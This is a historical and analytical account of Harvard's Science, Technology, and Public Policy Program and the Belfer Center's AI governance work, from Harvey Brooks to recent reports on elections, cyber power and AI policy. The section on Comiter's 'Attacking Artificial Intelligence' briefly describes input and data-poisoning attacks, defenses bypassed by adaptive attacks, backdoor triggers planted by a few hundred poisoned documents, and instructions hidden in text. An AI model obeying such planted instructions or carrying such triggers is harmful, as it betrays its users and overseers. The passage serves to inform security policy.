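# Harvard's Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program and the Belfer Center's work on AI governance

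## The program and its directors since 1958

The Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program (STPP) is a research and fellowship program at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research center at the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government. The Belfer Center studies international security, science and technology policy, and energy and environment policy. STPP has worked mostly on energy, nuclear weapons and materials, and how governments support innovation. Most of the Belfer Center's work on artificial intelligence came from other units, such as the Technology and Public Purpose Project (TAPP), which former defense secretary Ash Carter founded.

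STPP goes back to a 1958 seminar. The biochemist Paul Doty started the center in 1973, as the Program for Science and International Affairs, because universities then offered no courses on arms control. The center took its present name in 1997 after a new endowment from Robert and Renée Belfer, according to the Belfer Center's *Our History*. Doty was its first director. Ash Carter held the post twice. The Belfer Center's *Spring 2015 Newsletter* (2015) described him as a former director when he became secretary of defense. Graham Allison, who had earlier built up the Kennedy School as its dean, ran the center from the 1990s until 2017, when Carter returned to succeed him, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Former U.S. Secretary of Defense to head Harvard's Belfer Center* (2017). Carter died in October 2022, and Meghan O'Sullivan, a former deputy national security adviser, became director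 the next year.

### Harvey Brooks

In 1958 Don Price, who headed the Harvard school of public administration that later became the Kennedy School, invited the physicist Harvey Brooks to join a seminar on science and public policy. Brooks, by then Harvard's dean of engineering, had worked on a homing torpedo during World War II and on nuclear reactors at General Electric after it. Also in 1958, he joined the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower had brought into the White House after Sputnik. The seminar grew into a program, and Brooks directed it until 1986.

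The program has no firm founding date. The Belfer Center's web page *Science, Technology, and Public Policy* describes a tradition of "nearly four decades", which suggests the program began in the later 1970s. That is consistent with Brooks taking up a chair at the Kennedy School in 1976.

Brooks is best known for distinguishing "science for policy" from "policy for science", which people had lumped together as science policy. The first means using scientific knowledge to help settle a public question, such as whether a reactor near Detroit would be safe. The second means deciding how much research the government should pay for and how to organise it. *Harvey Brooks* (Branscomb, 2014), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, places the distinction in the Kennedy years, when the White House asked Brooks to study how federal agencies supported science. Brooks pointed out that presidents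 almost always want the first kind of advice, while scientists care keenly about the second. He credited the distinction to W. O. Baker of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

The same scientists give both kinds of advice, but they have a stake in policy for science. Brooks's Harvard colleagues called it the "self-serving" aspect in a memorial minute, the Harvard Gazette's *Harvey Brooks* (2005). Brooks recalled that science for policy in the 1950s and 1960s meant advising on how to reach goals that nearly everyone shared, chiefly in defense and space. When some scientists doubted the wisdom of sending people to the moon, Kennedy thanked them, said that the decision was political and asked them to help carry it out cheaply. Goals and means were harder to separate on environmental questions, because experts and citizens disagreed about the goals as well.

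Early on, Brooks had chaired what he called "endless adversarial hearings" over the Detroit reactor, with the physicist Hans Bethe among the company's witnesses and the young Ralph Nader leading the opponents. At that time the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and housed the committee that checked its safety. Congress later gave responsibility for safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Brooks was never sure that this was wise. He thought the old committee had done the better job, and that the split had set government and industry against each other and done much to ruin the industry, though he acknowledged that the industry's own failings had contributed. His view is unfashionable and rests more on his own experience than on any comparison of safety records.

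Brooks's most lasting institution-building was in Washington. In 1963 the National Academy of Sciences contracted with a House committee to study technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions. Brooks led the work for the Academy. In 1969 he chaired the group that wrote *Technology: Processes of Assessment and Choice*, which examined whether policy makers needed a permanent capacity for such assessment and what it would need to succeed. Three years later Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, an independent agency answering to both parties, which operated until a new Congress cut its funding in 1995. Branscomb calls Brooks the office's "intellectual father". He was writing a memorial to a friend and predecessor, and he acknowledges that many other scholars took part, but the sequence of contract, report and agency supports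 his description.

### The IBM gift

While Brooks was working on assessment for Congress, Harvard received a large gift from IBM to study much the same subject. Accounts of the gift disagree. Branscomb puts it at $10 million and dates it to 1968. But in May 1964, Hertzberg's *IBM Gives Harvard $5 Million Grant For Study of Effects of Automation* reported that Harvard's president and IBM's chairman, Thomas J. Watson Jr., had jointly announced $5 million over ten years for a University Program on Technology and Society. In January 1969, The Harvard Crimson's *Technology Makes Us 'Individuals'* gave the same sum and starting year. The earlier date and smaller figure are much more reliable. Although Branscomb had been IBM's chief scientist, he took that job some years after the gift and was writing half a century later.

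The motive is less in doubt. Watson was worried by the widespread fear that computers would take people's jobs. Emmanuel Mesthene, who directed the Harvard study, told the student newspaper that the university had turned down IBM's first offer because it covered only automation and employment, and accepted once IBM widened it to technology and society. Economists on the project soon concluded that computers would create at least as many jobs as they displaced.

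Mesthene's own report went further and found that technology had given most Americans more choice and a stronger sense of individual worth. These findings suited IBM, which had paid for the work, but Mesthene maintained that the company had kept out of it. He also warned that government would depend more and more on technical experts, and that citizens could not hold those experts to account without working much harder to understand them.

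Brooks was on the study's faculty committee from the start and, by Branscomb's account, later took over the study and widened it again to cover how the social sciences should deal with technology. Harvard closed the program by 1972 and used what remained of IBM's gift, which was meant for another purpose, to endow the Benjamin Peirce professorship of technology and public policy. Brooks became its first holder in 1976, according to the Harvard archivists' biography in SNAC's *Brooks, Harvey*.

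### Branscomb and the internet

Lewis Branscomb took over as director on October 1, 1986. Gerber's *IBM Scientist is Named to K-School Post* described the program at the time as studying government support for research and the government's role in testing new technologies. Branscomb was a physicist who had run the National Bureau of Standards under Nixon before going to IBM. In his ten years as director, he made information technology a main subject and persuaded IBM to endow the program itself, a gift separate from the one of 1964. John Holdren, the next director, told Montgomery in *Harvard Kennedy School Professor Emeritus Lewis Branscomb, 'A Giant Among Giants,' Dies* that every director since has relied partly on that endowment.

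Branscomb's *S & T Information Policy in the Context of a Diffusion Oriented National Technology Policy* (1992) illustrates what STPP argued in those years. It draws on the economist Henry Ergas's distinction between mission-oriented and diffusion-oriented technology policy. Under a mission-oriented policy, which the United States, Britain and France followed, a government sets a grand technical goal and pays for huge projects to reach it. Under a diffusion-oriented policy, which Germany, Switzerland and Sweden followed, it helps ordinary firms and workers find, absorb and use existing technical knowledge.

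Branscomb wanted the United States to move toward the second. The country spent about the same share of its national product on research as Japan or Germany, 2.8 to 2.9 percent, but only 1.8 percent on civilian research. Either military research was giving American companies an enormous commercial advantage, which he said very few people believed, or the country was neglecting research that industry could use. The big federal projects had a mixed record. He granted that they produced spin-offs, but these were neither free nor automatic, so the government had to make a deliberate effort to spread knowledge.

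The argument relied heavily on the success of Japan and Germany, and this part has held up least well, since Japan's growth stalled in the same decade. The internet complicates the case for both sides. The Pentagon paid for its first version, a clear example of mission policy, but it spread because anybody could read and use its technical standards.

By then STPP had a group working on the internet. Brian Kahin founded the Information Infrastructure Project at the Kennedy School in 1989 and directed it until 1997. His author biography, OpenMind's *Brian Kahin*, calls it the first academic program on the internet's social, economic and policy implications. An author biography is weak evidence that the project was first, but it certainly started early, before most people had heard of the web. The project brought the people who ran the network to Harvard to explain their work. At one faculty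 seminar, described in the Belfer Center's *HIIP Re-Cap*, the president of ICANN spoke, and an assistant professor of public policy and a law professor responded. ICANN was the body the Clinton administration had called for to take over the management of internet names and addresses from the government.

### Holdren and the turn to nuclear and energy policy

Brooks and Branscomb had run STPP for decades between them before Holdren arrived in July 1996, so the center is mistaken when it describes Holdren's term as the "initial leadership" on the program's current web page. Holdren himself gave the correct count in 2009, when he welcomed his successor as "the fourth director".

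Holdren was a physicist who had worked on fusion and then on energy and arms control. In the late 1970s he served on the National Academy's committee on nuclear and other energy systems, which Brooks co-chaired. The committee's report ran to about 700 pages and included 79 comments added by members, most of them by Brooks or Holdren. Under Holdren, energy and nuclear policy became central to STPP's work.

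*Science Technology & Public Policy Program*, the program's chapter in the Belfer Center's 1998–99 annual report, is the best record of how STPP worked day to day. The program's staff asked three questions: how science and technology interact with the institutions that make public policy, how those interactions affect the mix of benefits, costs and risks that society gets from technology, and how people could improve the interactions. These questions are broad enough to cover nearly anything, so the projects are a better guide to the program's work.

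The largest part of the chapter is about Managing the Atom, a project that STPP housed but ran jointly with the center's security and environment programs. Russia's financial collapse in August 1998 had left guards at nuclear sites unpaid, and some abandoned their posts to look for food. Matthew Bunn, STPP's assistant director, and his colleagues drew up plans for securing Russia's nuclear material, gave reporters a running list of incidents, and lobbied the Energy Department, the White House and Congress. The administration then asked for $145 million for this work in the 2000 budget, up from the roughly $105 million it had planned.

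Holdren led the second big project, on energy innovation, and pursued much of it as a member of President Clinton's committee of science advisers. In 1997 a panel under Holdren recommended raising federal spending on applied energy research from $1.3 billion a year to $2.4 billion, with an extra $0.5 billion in the first year. The administration asked Congress for about 60 percent of that first-year increase, and Congress approved two-thirds of the request, or about 40 percent of what the panel had recommended.

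The program wrote this account of its own influence, and nobody can check how much of the money would have come anyway. In the passage on energy, the program acknowledges that many factors shape a budget. Its closeness to government also warrants some skepticism. The Energy Department paid for some of Managing the Atom's studies of spent nuclear fuel in the same year that its secretary asked the center to review the department's nuclear security programs. Still, the project's members were willing to say things the department did not want to hear. They had opposed the privatization of the government's uranium enrichment company because they thought it would wreck an agreement to buy Russian bomb-grade uranium, and when the deal did run into trouble, they helped to rescue it.

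### What the fellows did

The program listed thirteen research fellows that year. Six worked on the Information Infrastructure Project, three on energy research and one on Managing the Atom. The other three had no project in their titles. The nuclear chapter includes several more Managing the Atom fellows, presumably listed under the other two programs that ran it.

Fellows held research appointments, usually within one of the projects. Some were finishing a doctorate and others had recently earned one. They researched a subject of their own that fitted the project, published the results as a discussion paper or an article, and presented them to officials when they could. James Walsh, a predoctoral fellow, wrote his dissertation on why Egypt and Australia had considered nuclear weapons and then rejected them. He concluded that domestic politics and the interests of government agencies explained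 more than outside threats did. Allison Macfarlane, a geologist, built a database of every site in the former Soviet Union that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and argued that Yucca Mountain in Nevada was a poor place to store spent fuel on the surface, partly because of earthquakes. She later chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Fellows also did staff work for the faculty's outside commitments. While Holdren chaired a second White House panel, on international cooperation in energy, the energy group spent most of its fortnightly meetings reviewing the panel's drafts. Paul de Sa, a fellow, assisted Holdren on the study and led the writing of a chapter of the final report. This work gave young researchers an unusual way into government. It also meant that some of STPP's work was published under other bodies' names and is missing from a list of its own publications.

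### Narayanamurti, and Juma on resistance to new technology

Holdren left in January 2009 to become President Obama's science adviser and then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). In April Allison named Venkatesh Narayanamurti as Holdren's successor in a Belfer Center press release, *Venkatesh "Venky" Narayanamurti Named Director of Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program*. Narayanamurti had directed solid-state research at Bell Laboratories and, like Brooks, came to the program after serving as Harvard's dean of engineering. He also took the chair founded with IBM's money. He meant to tie the program more closely to the engineering school. By 2012 the Belfer Center's *People* page listed Laura Diaz Anadon, a chemical engineer with a Kennedy School degree in public policy, as associate director of STPP and head of its energy innovation group.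 By then Narayanamurti was also helping to lead a research project on cyberspace and international relations.

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy who had run the United Nations biodiversity convention, wrote the program's most general book about technology in these years. He joined STPP as a senior fellow in 1998–99 and later directed its Science, Technology, and Globalization Project. His book, *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), is a history of six centuries of disputes over new things, from coffee to genetically modified crops. Juma argues that people usually oppose a technology because they expect to lose income, standing, or a way of life, and seldom merely because it is new. In his account, opposition is fiercest when people expect the gains to go to a few and the risks to fall on everyone else, and what they expect matters more than whether they are right.

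Juma's cases include margarine, which a French chemist invented in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter. American dairy farmers saw the threat at once and called margarine unwholesome and fraudulent. In 1886 they got Congress to tax it at two cents a pound. Many states forbade makers to colour it yellow, and a few required them to dye it pink. Congress did not repeal the federal tax until 1950. The farmers organised because they stood to lose a great deal, while each consumer stood to gain only a little. Juma concludes that governments should consider early on who gains and who loses, and not treat every objection as ignorance that better information would cure.

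Juma's choice of cases is the weak point. Coffee, margarine, mechanical refrigeration and recorded music all won acceptance in the end, so readers know from the start that the opponents failed and can easily assume they were just protecting their financial interests. A book about asbestos and leaded petrol would be different, because incumbents sold those new products and too few people resisted them. Juma's theory can cover such cases by counting harm to health as a loss. But once loss includes health, income, identity and belief, it is hard to think of an objection that would count against the theory. The theory is more useful for suggesting questions to ask about a dispute than for predicting one.

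### Schrag, and Holdren again

Narayanamurti stepped down in 2015. His successor was Daniel Schrag, a geologist who studies climate and energy and sat on Obama's council of science advisers. The Belfer Center's announcement of the appointment listed cybersecurity among the program's fields, which suggested that STPP might become the center's home for digital questions. When the Belfer family gave $15 million in January 2016, the center launched a Cyber Security Project inside a wider cyber initiative "under the auspices" of Schrag. But the project had its own head, the former Pentagon official Michael Sulmeyer, and its own circle of strategists and lawyers, and it developed as a separate group.

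Holdren returned in February 2017 (Holdren 2025, *CV*) and has directed STPP jointly with Schrag since then. With a climate scientist and an energy physicist in charge, the program has focused mainly on carbon-free power and the electric grid. Holdren did bring some experience of AI policy from Washington, where OSTP under his direction had helped produce the White House's 2016 reports on AI.

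## First reports on artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2022

The Obama White House issued its main reports on AI in late 2016, while Holdren was still running OSTP. These were government reports, not STPP's, and Holdren returned to the program only after leaving office. The Belfer Center began publishing its own papers on AI the next year, through parts of the center other than STPP.

### The White House reports of 2016

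The first report was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Holdren chaired the council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. OSTP had helped run five public workshops that year and collected 161 written comments.

Instead of proposing a law or an agency for AI as such, the council wanted each agency to start with a product it already regulated, such as a car or an aircraft, and ask which risks AI added and which it removed. The agency could keep its existing rules if they dealt with those risks. Otherwise, it should adapt them, keeping compliance costs down where it could do so safely. Drones were one of the council's main examples. A rule that took effect in August 2016 let licensed operators fly small drones by day, within sight and at up to 400 feet, and the aviation agency planned to relax these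 limits as it received flight data.

Most of the people who sent comments also opposed broad regulation, but this is weak support because people who answer such requests rarely represent the general public. The council was more convincing when it said that agencies could not regulate AI well without technical experts senior enough to take part in the decisions.

The council asked for steady growth in research spending, above all on basic research. The federal government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. A company that does basic research pays the whole cost while everybody shares the benefit, so companies do too little of it. The council cited estimates that total research spending was between a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for economic growth.

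Its forecast has aged badly. The council agreed with what it took to be the industry consensus that AI able to match people across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away. In his covering letter, Holdren called such AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. But the council also cited a survey in which half of the researchers thought it at least 50 percent likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036. The council gave an example of a hard problem that might lead to general AI, which was to build a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian, all of which ordinary chatbots now do.

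The council concluded that worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the worries were justified: address existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on later ones. This reasoning holds only if very capable systems are a long way off. A government that thought they might arrive within ten years would also want to know who was building them, and to test them before release. The council partly recognized this, since it asked companies to tell the government when they were likely to reach major milestones.

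In December, the Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a report on jobs that Holdren signed with the president's economic and domestic advisers. Estimates of the share of jobs threatened over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent. For comparison, shrinking and closing businesses cut about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses added slightly more. The advisers expected automation to hurt mainly lower-paid and less-educated workers. They wanted the government to invest in AI, fund education and training, and strengthen the safety net, partly through wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paying one.

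The expectation about lower-paid workers now looks doubtful. Language models turned out to be good at office work. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated better-paid occupations as generally more exposed to these models, though exposed workers will not necessarily lose their jobs.

### What later administrations kept

The strategic plan for federal AI research, which OSTP issued alongside the October report, lasted best. The first Trump administration revised it in 2019 but left many of the goals largely unchanged, according to VentureBeat's *White House calls for collaboration with businesses and international allies* (2019). The revision added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with industry and universities, to the original seven, according to FEDmanager's *White House Updates AI Strategy*. The Biden administration updated the plan again in 2023. In April 2025 the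 second Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite it, and NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* collects the answers.

The first Trump administration also kept the light approach to regulation and emphasized it more. Its one-year progress report listed limits on new rules among its achievements, according to Inside Global Tech's *Trump Administration Releases American Artificial Intelligence Initiative’s One Year Annual Report* (2020). The administration still supported worker training, but it did not keep the wage insurance or the stronger safety net. President Biden moved away from the light approach in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

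In 2026 the White House took up superintelligence, which Holdren's council had assumed could wait, but it kept the earlier light approach to regulation. An executive order that year asked AI companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing such models in August but kept it private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. On September 29 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry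 accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### A guide for officials

The Belfer Center's first AI paper of this period came from its Cyber Project, then called the Cyber Security Project. Buchanan and Miller wrote *Machine Learning for Policymakers* (2017) to explain the technology to officials who had to make decisions about it.

A programmer writes the rules for ordinary software, but a machine learning algorithm works them out from examples. To catch fraudulent logins, for example, a company collects past logins, marks each as honest or fraudulent, and sets some aside. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model sorts the remaining logins well, and the company then tests the model on the ones it set aside. Most of the policy problems follow from this procedure. If the examples are biased, the model will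 probably be biased too. Because the rule consists of millions of numbers, its makers may be unable to explain why it flagged a particular person.

Buchanan and Miller wanted governments to encourage the sharing of useful data, use machine learning in their own operations, and support research and education, particularly on privacy, security and explainability. The research priorities have held up well, since all three problems remain unsolved, but the advice on data is more dated. In June 2017, the same month their paper appeared, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies trained these models mostly on text from the open web, so the main dispute over data came to be about copyright, and access to computing power came to matter at least as much as data. Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020)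 puts computing power alongside data and algorithms.

### Lessons from earlier weapons

In July 2017 the Belfer Center published Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American spy agencies, sponsored the report. Allen complained that the White House had yet to address what AI meant for the military, according to Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change* (2017). This was a little harsh, because Holdren's council had discussed autonomous weapons, though only briefly and mainly as a question of international law.

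Allen and Chan expected AI to change national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. They compared these four technologies by how destructive each was, how much it cost, how hard it was to build, how widely civilians used it, and how easily a government could monitor it. AI looked potentially destructive and cheap, useful to civilians as well as militaries, and hard to monitor. They concluded that governments could not keep AI out of war and should try to manage it.

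Allen and Chan drew two of their main lessons from the history of aircraft. Governments meeting at The Hague in 1899 banned bombing from the air, but they were doing it by the First World War. Allen and Chan took this to mean that some arms races are unavoidable. In 1946 Britain sold Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union, whose engineers copied them for the MiG-15 fighters that fought American pilots in Korea. Allen and Chan concluded that a government has to promote a civilian industry and restrain it at the same time. They used biological weapons to show that a country's interests can change. The United States gave up these weapons in 1969, partly, they argued, because the weapons were getting cheaper, and a superpower has little reason to encourage a weapon that anyone can make. In all four cases, they found that safety improved once a government set up an organization to oversee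 it and gave that organization money and authority.

"Artificial Intelligence and National Security" (2017) proposed three goals: keeping America's technological lead, supporting peaceful use of AI and reducing the risk of catastrophe. Its eleven recommendations called for the Defense Department to run war games about AI, pay for long-term analysis and invest in ways to defeat enemy AI. They also called for the government to study which uses of AI to restrict by treaty, create dedicated AI safety organizations and look for ways to detect forged audio and video.

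The analogies are uneven. The 1899 ban covered balloons and similar new methods and ran for only five years, and Germany and France declined to join when others renewed it in 1907. It is therefore poor evidence that states will break a ban they have firmly accepted. A fifth case, blinding laser weapons, would have supported the opposite conclusion, since governments banned them in 1995, before any army had made serious use of them, and have largely kept to the ban. The biological weapons case is less comforting than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly expanded its program. All four technologies turned out to matter, so they can show what governments do about a transformative technology, but not that AI would be one.

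The nuclear comparison is also limited because governments built the first bombs and controlled the uranium, while private companies lead in AI. But advanced AI needs large numbers of specialized chips that very few firms can make, so it is easier to restrict than Allen and Chan supposed. The United States applied the lesson of the Nene engine to the chip industry, which Allen and Chan had hardly considered, when it limited chip exports to China in October 2022.

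Their specific predictions have held up fairly well. They expected AI to take over much of the skilled labor in hacking, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty targets. They expected convincing forgeries, and in 2024 criminals used a video call with fake colleagues to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. The government did set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, though the second Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name.

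The claim that small countries with an edge in AI would "punch far above their weight" has held up less well. The cost of leading models has risen enormously. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and all of Europe three.

### Attacks that patches do not fix

In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, which the Belfer Center published under its own name in August 2019, computer scientist Marcus Comiter examined weaknesses in AI systems. Ordinary hackers usually exploit a mistake in the code, which the software's maker can patch. Comiter argued that machine learning is different because the weakness lies in how it works. A model relies on statistical patterns that may differ from what a person would notice, so someone who changes those patterns can change the result even if the code has no mistakes.

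Comiter distinguished input attacks, in which someone alters the input to a finished system, from poisoning attacks, in which someone corrupts the data used to train it. In an input attack, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign might make a self-driving car misread it. Comiter worried most about the military, the police, the filters that keep illegal material off websites, and jobs where AI was replacing human judgment.

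Since no patch would fix the problem, he wanted rules about where and how people used AI. He called them AI security compliance programs and modeled them on the standards that payment card companies impose on shops. Before adopting a system, an organization would ask how easily someone could attack it, how much harm an attack would do, and whether there was another way to do the job. It might then decide to keep a person in charge or not to use AI at all. An organization that went ahead would have to guard its data and models, watch for attacks and prepare a response, including a list of other systems built on the same data. Regulators would make compliance compulsory for government and other high-risk uses.

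The technical claim has held up well. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defenses for language models and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The same year, Anthropic and two British institutes found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and that larger models needed no more than smaller ones. Comiter's emphasis on physical objects has held up less well, since common attacks now hide instructions in text that a model reads.

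The policy is harder to judge, because few governments have tried it. The European Union came closest with its AI Act of 2024, which requires high-risk systems to have protections against poisoned data and manipulated inputs. Compliance can also become a formality that doesn't prevent attacks. The retailer Target passed its card-security review shortly before thieves stole some 40 million card numbers in 2013. The best part of Comiter's proposal is its first step, deciding whether to use AI at all, because it does not depend on a defense that may fail.

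### When defense looks like attack

While at the Cyber Project, Buchanan also published *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), which grew out of a doctorate at King's College London. The book argues that hacking worsens what political scientists have long called the security dilemma, in which a state that arms only to protect itself frightens its neighbors into arming too, and everyone ends up less safe.

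For example, American planners who want to be able to shut down a Chinese military network in a war have to break into it during peacetime, because hackers may need months to get in and learn how it works. Even if the Americans want only to defend themselves, they have a good reason to break in, since the surest way to learn what Chinese hackers will try next is to watch them at work. If Chinese technicians discover the intruder, they cannot easily tell whether the purpose is attack or defense, and an intruder who came to watch could later do damage. China's leaders therefore assume the worst and order intrusions of their own, either to find out more or to have a reply ready. If American technicians discover those intrusions, they reason in the same way.

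The usual remedies do not help much. Inspectors can count a state's missiles, but its hacking tools become useless once a rival sees them. Buchanan recommended better basic defenses, talks between rivals, and goodwill gestures that give up an advantage, such as telling software makers about flaws instead of saving them for spying.

Events have supported the first step of Buchanan's argument. In February 2024 American agencies announced that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into energy, water and transport networks to prepare for possible sabotage. But the agencies inferred this purpose from the targets, which had little value for spies, so intentions are sometimes easier to read than Buchanan allowed. His book describes states' suspicion of one another better than it predicts their response, since it is doubtful that fear leads to escalation. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued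 in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) that states rarely respond to hacking with anything more severe, partly because its effects are limited and uncertain.

Buchanan moved to Georgetown University and then to the Biden White House, where he became special adviser on AI and helped shape the October 2023 executive order. He has since taught at Johns Hopkins University. In March 2025, less than nine years after Holdren's council had said general AI was decades away, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that he expected extraordinarily capable AI systems, quite likely during Trump's term.

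### Carter and TAPP

In November 2012, before any of these papers appeared, Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials could still approve a weapon that chose its own targets if they reviewed it before development and again before the military fielded it, and some defensive systems needed no special review. People often mistakenly describe the directive as a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. The word "appropriate" left a lot open to interpretation, which is perhaps why the Pentagon kept the phrase when it revised the directive in 2023.

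Carter returned to the subject in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), an essay in the journal *Dædalus*. Writing as an engineer and former official, he argued that the complexity of AI was no excuse for immoral results. If a strike killed civilians, he said, no defense secretary could face the press and blame the machine. The people responsible had to be able to give a better explanation, and designers could help them by making an algorithm's reasoning easier to trace, keeping records of where data came from, and matching the amount of human checking to what was at stake.

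This is convincing as a rule about responsibility, but as an engineering requirement it suits a single-purpose targeting system better than a large language model, whose makers cannot fully trace its reasoning or vouch for all its training data. Responsible use of such a model therefore depends mostly on Carter's third point, the human check, and a hurried officer may simply approve the model's suggestions.

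After returning to Harvard in 2017, Carter founded TAPP to get technologists, companies and governments to steer new technology toward the public good. Its Tech Factsheets for Policymakers were short guides for officials and their staff on subjects from gene editing to facial recognition. The Belfer Center's *Technology Factsheet* on machine learning begins by explaining how an algorithm uses patterns in data to make predictions about new data. The factsheets generally went on to cover a technology's uses, the public concerns it raised and the rules that already applied to it.

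The factsheets did in a small way what the Office of Technology Assessment had done for Congress until 1995. In 2019 TAPP also published a study of how Congress could rebuild its scientific expertise. But the factsheets, a few pages each by students and staff, could not replace the office's long investigations and quickly went out of date. The project also depended heavily on Carter's name and contacts. It faded after he died in October 2022, and newer Belfer programs took over its subjects.

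## Elections, cyber power and competition with China, 2017 to 2025

From 2017, Ash Carter ran the Belfer Center with co-director Eric Rosenbach. Rosenbach had overseen cyber policy at the Pentagon and then served as Carter's chief of staff there. At the center, he led the work on protecting elections, advised the team that first ranked countries by cyber power, and later directed the program that ranked them by technology. Graham Allison, who had just stepped down as director, wrote mostly about the rivalry between the United States and China.

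### Protecting campaigns from hackers

In March 2016 Russian military hackers sent John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, a fake security alert from Google. The link led to a page that captured his account's password, and thousands of his emails appeared online in the last weeks before the election. In July 2017 the Belfer Center launched the Defending Digital Democracy Project. Rosenbach led it with Robby Mook, Clinton's campaign manager, and Matt Rhoades, who had managed Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign. They wanted to find tools and strategies for protecting elections, according to the center's *Defending Digital Democracy Project Aims to Protect Election Integrity*.

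The project's first guide, the *Cybersecurity Campaign Playbook*, came out in November 2017. Campaigns are hard to secure because they grow quickly, spend their money on winning votes and depend on volunteers who use their own phones and laptops. The guide therefore began with five inexpensive steps: make the campaign's leader responsible for security, store files with a large cloud company, require a second proof of identity as well as a password, encrypt sensitive messages, and plan for a breach. The second proof, usually a code or a physical key, would probably have kept the Russians out of Podesta's account. According to the Belfer Center's announcement, the guide came with one handout for staff and another for candidates and their families. Monsky (2018) wrote a European edition under Debora Plunkett, a former National Security Agency official. Two American institutes that support democracy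 abroad, one linked to each major party, helped adapt the guide for other countries.

In early 2018 the project published separate guides for state and local election officials, including one on what to tell the public during an attack. It also brought officials from 38 states to Harvard to play through a simulated election in which systems failed and false rumors spread.

Attendance and new editions show that people wanted the help, but not whether it made anyone safer. Nobody seems to have compared campaigns that followed the advice with those that did not. The best evidence of a lasting effect is Defending Digital Campaigns, a nonprofit that grew out of the project. In May 2019 the Federal Election Commission allowed it to give campaigns free or low-cost security products, which might otherwise have counted as illegal corporate donations. Even so, Iranian hackers stole documents from Donald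 Trump's campaign in 2024, partly by breaking into the personal accounts of people connected to it.

### Schneier on AI and lawmaking

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who taught at the Kennedy School and was a fellow at the Belfer Center, was more worried about people who exploit a system without breaking into it. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, which the center published in 2021, he defined a hack as something that a system's rules permit but its designers did not intend. By this definition, a tax loophole is a hack of the tax code. Accountants find loopholes slowly, and legislators eventually close some of them. Schneier expected AI to find thousands of loopholes, much faster than any legislature could respond.

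Schneier developed the argument with Nathan Sanders, a data scientist. In 2023 they described how a lobbyist might use AI to produce what political scientists call microlegislation, small changes to a bill that help one narrow interest. Other people might not notice such a change, which could be as minor as an altered definition. A model would draft many possible amendments, estimate how much each was worth to the client and how likely it was to pass, and pick out the legislators worth lobbying.

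Their book, *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), is more hopeful. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and its sponsor then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Schneier and Sanders expect legislators to use AI to write longer and more detailed laws, which would shift power from the executive to the legislature because agencies would have fewer gaps to fill. AI could process benefit claims faster, but it could also let a president replace officials who might refuse an improper order with software that would obey it. Politicians can use AI to listen to voters as well as to persuade them. Takahiro Anno, a candidate for governor of Tokyo in 2024, had an AI avatar answer voters' questions around the clock. He lost, but won a seat in Japan's upper house the next year.

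Schneier and Sanders conclude that AI magnifies the power of whoever uses it, for good or ill. This is almost impossible to refute, since the winners of any future contest will have used AI. Their more specific claims are better. AI might well help an overworked legislature draft detailed laws, but lobbyists will have the same software, more money and established contacts. Schneier and Sanders want governments to build public AI models that are accountable to voters instead of shareholders. Such a model would be useful for routine government work, though few governments could afford one that matched the best commercial models. Schneier spent the 2025–26 academic year at the University of Toronto's Munk School, on leave from Harvard.

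### Ranking cyber powers

The China Cyber Policy Initiative, a small Belfer Center group that has since closed, published a ranking of national cyber power in September 2020. The ranking uses a composite index, which weights and combines many indicators into a single score. Schneier (2020), in *Ranking National Cyber Power*, was glad that someone had started the conversation but thought people should argue about the ranking's criteria and method.

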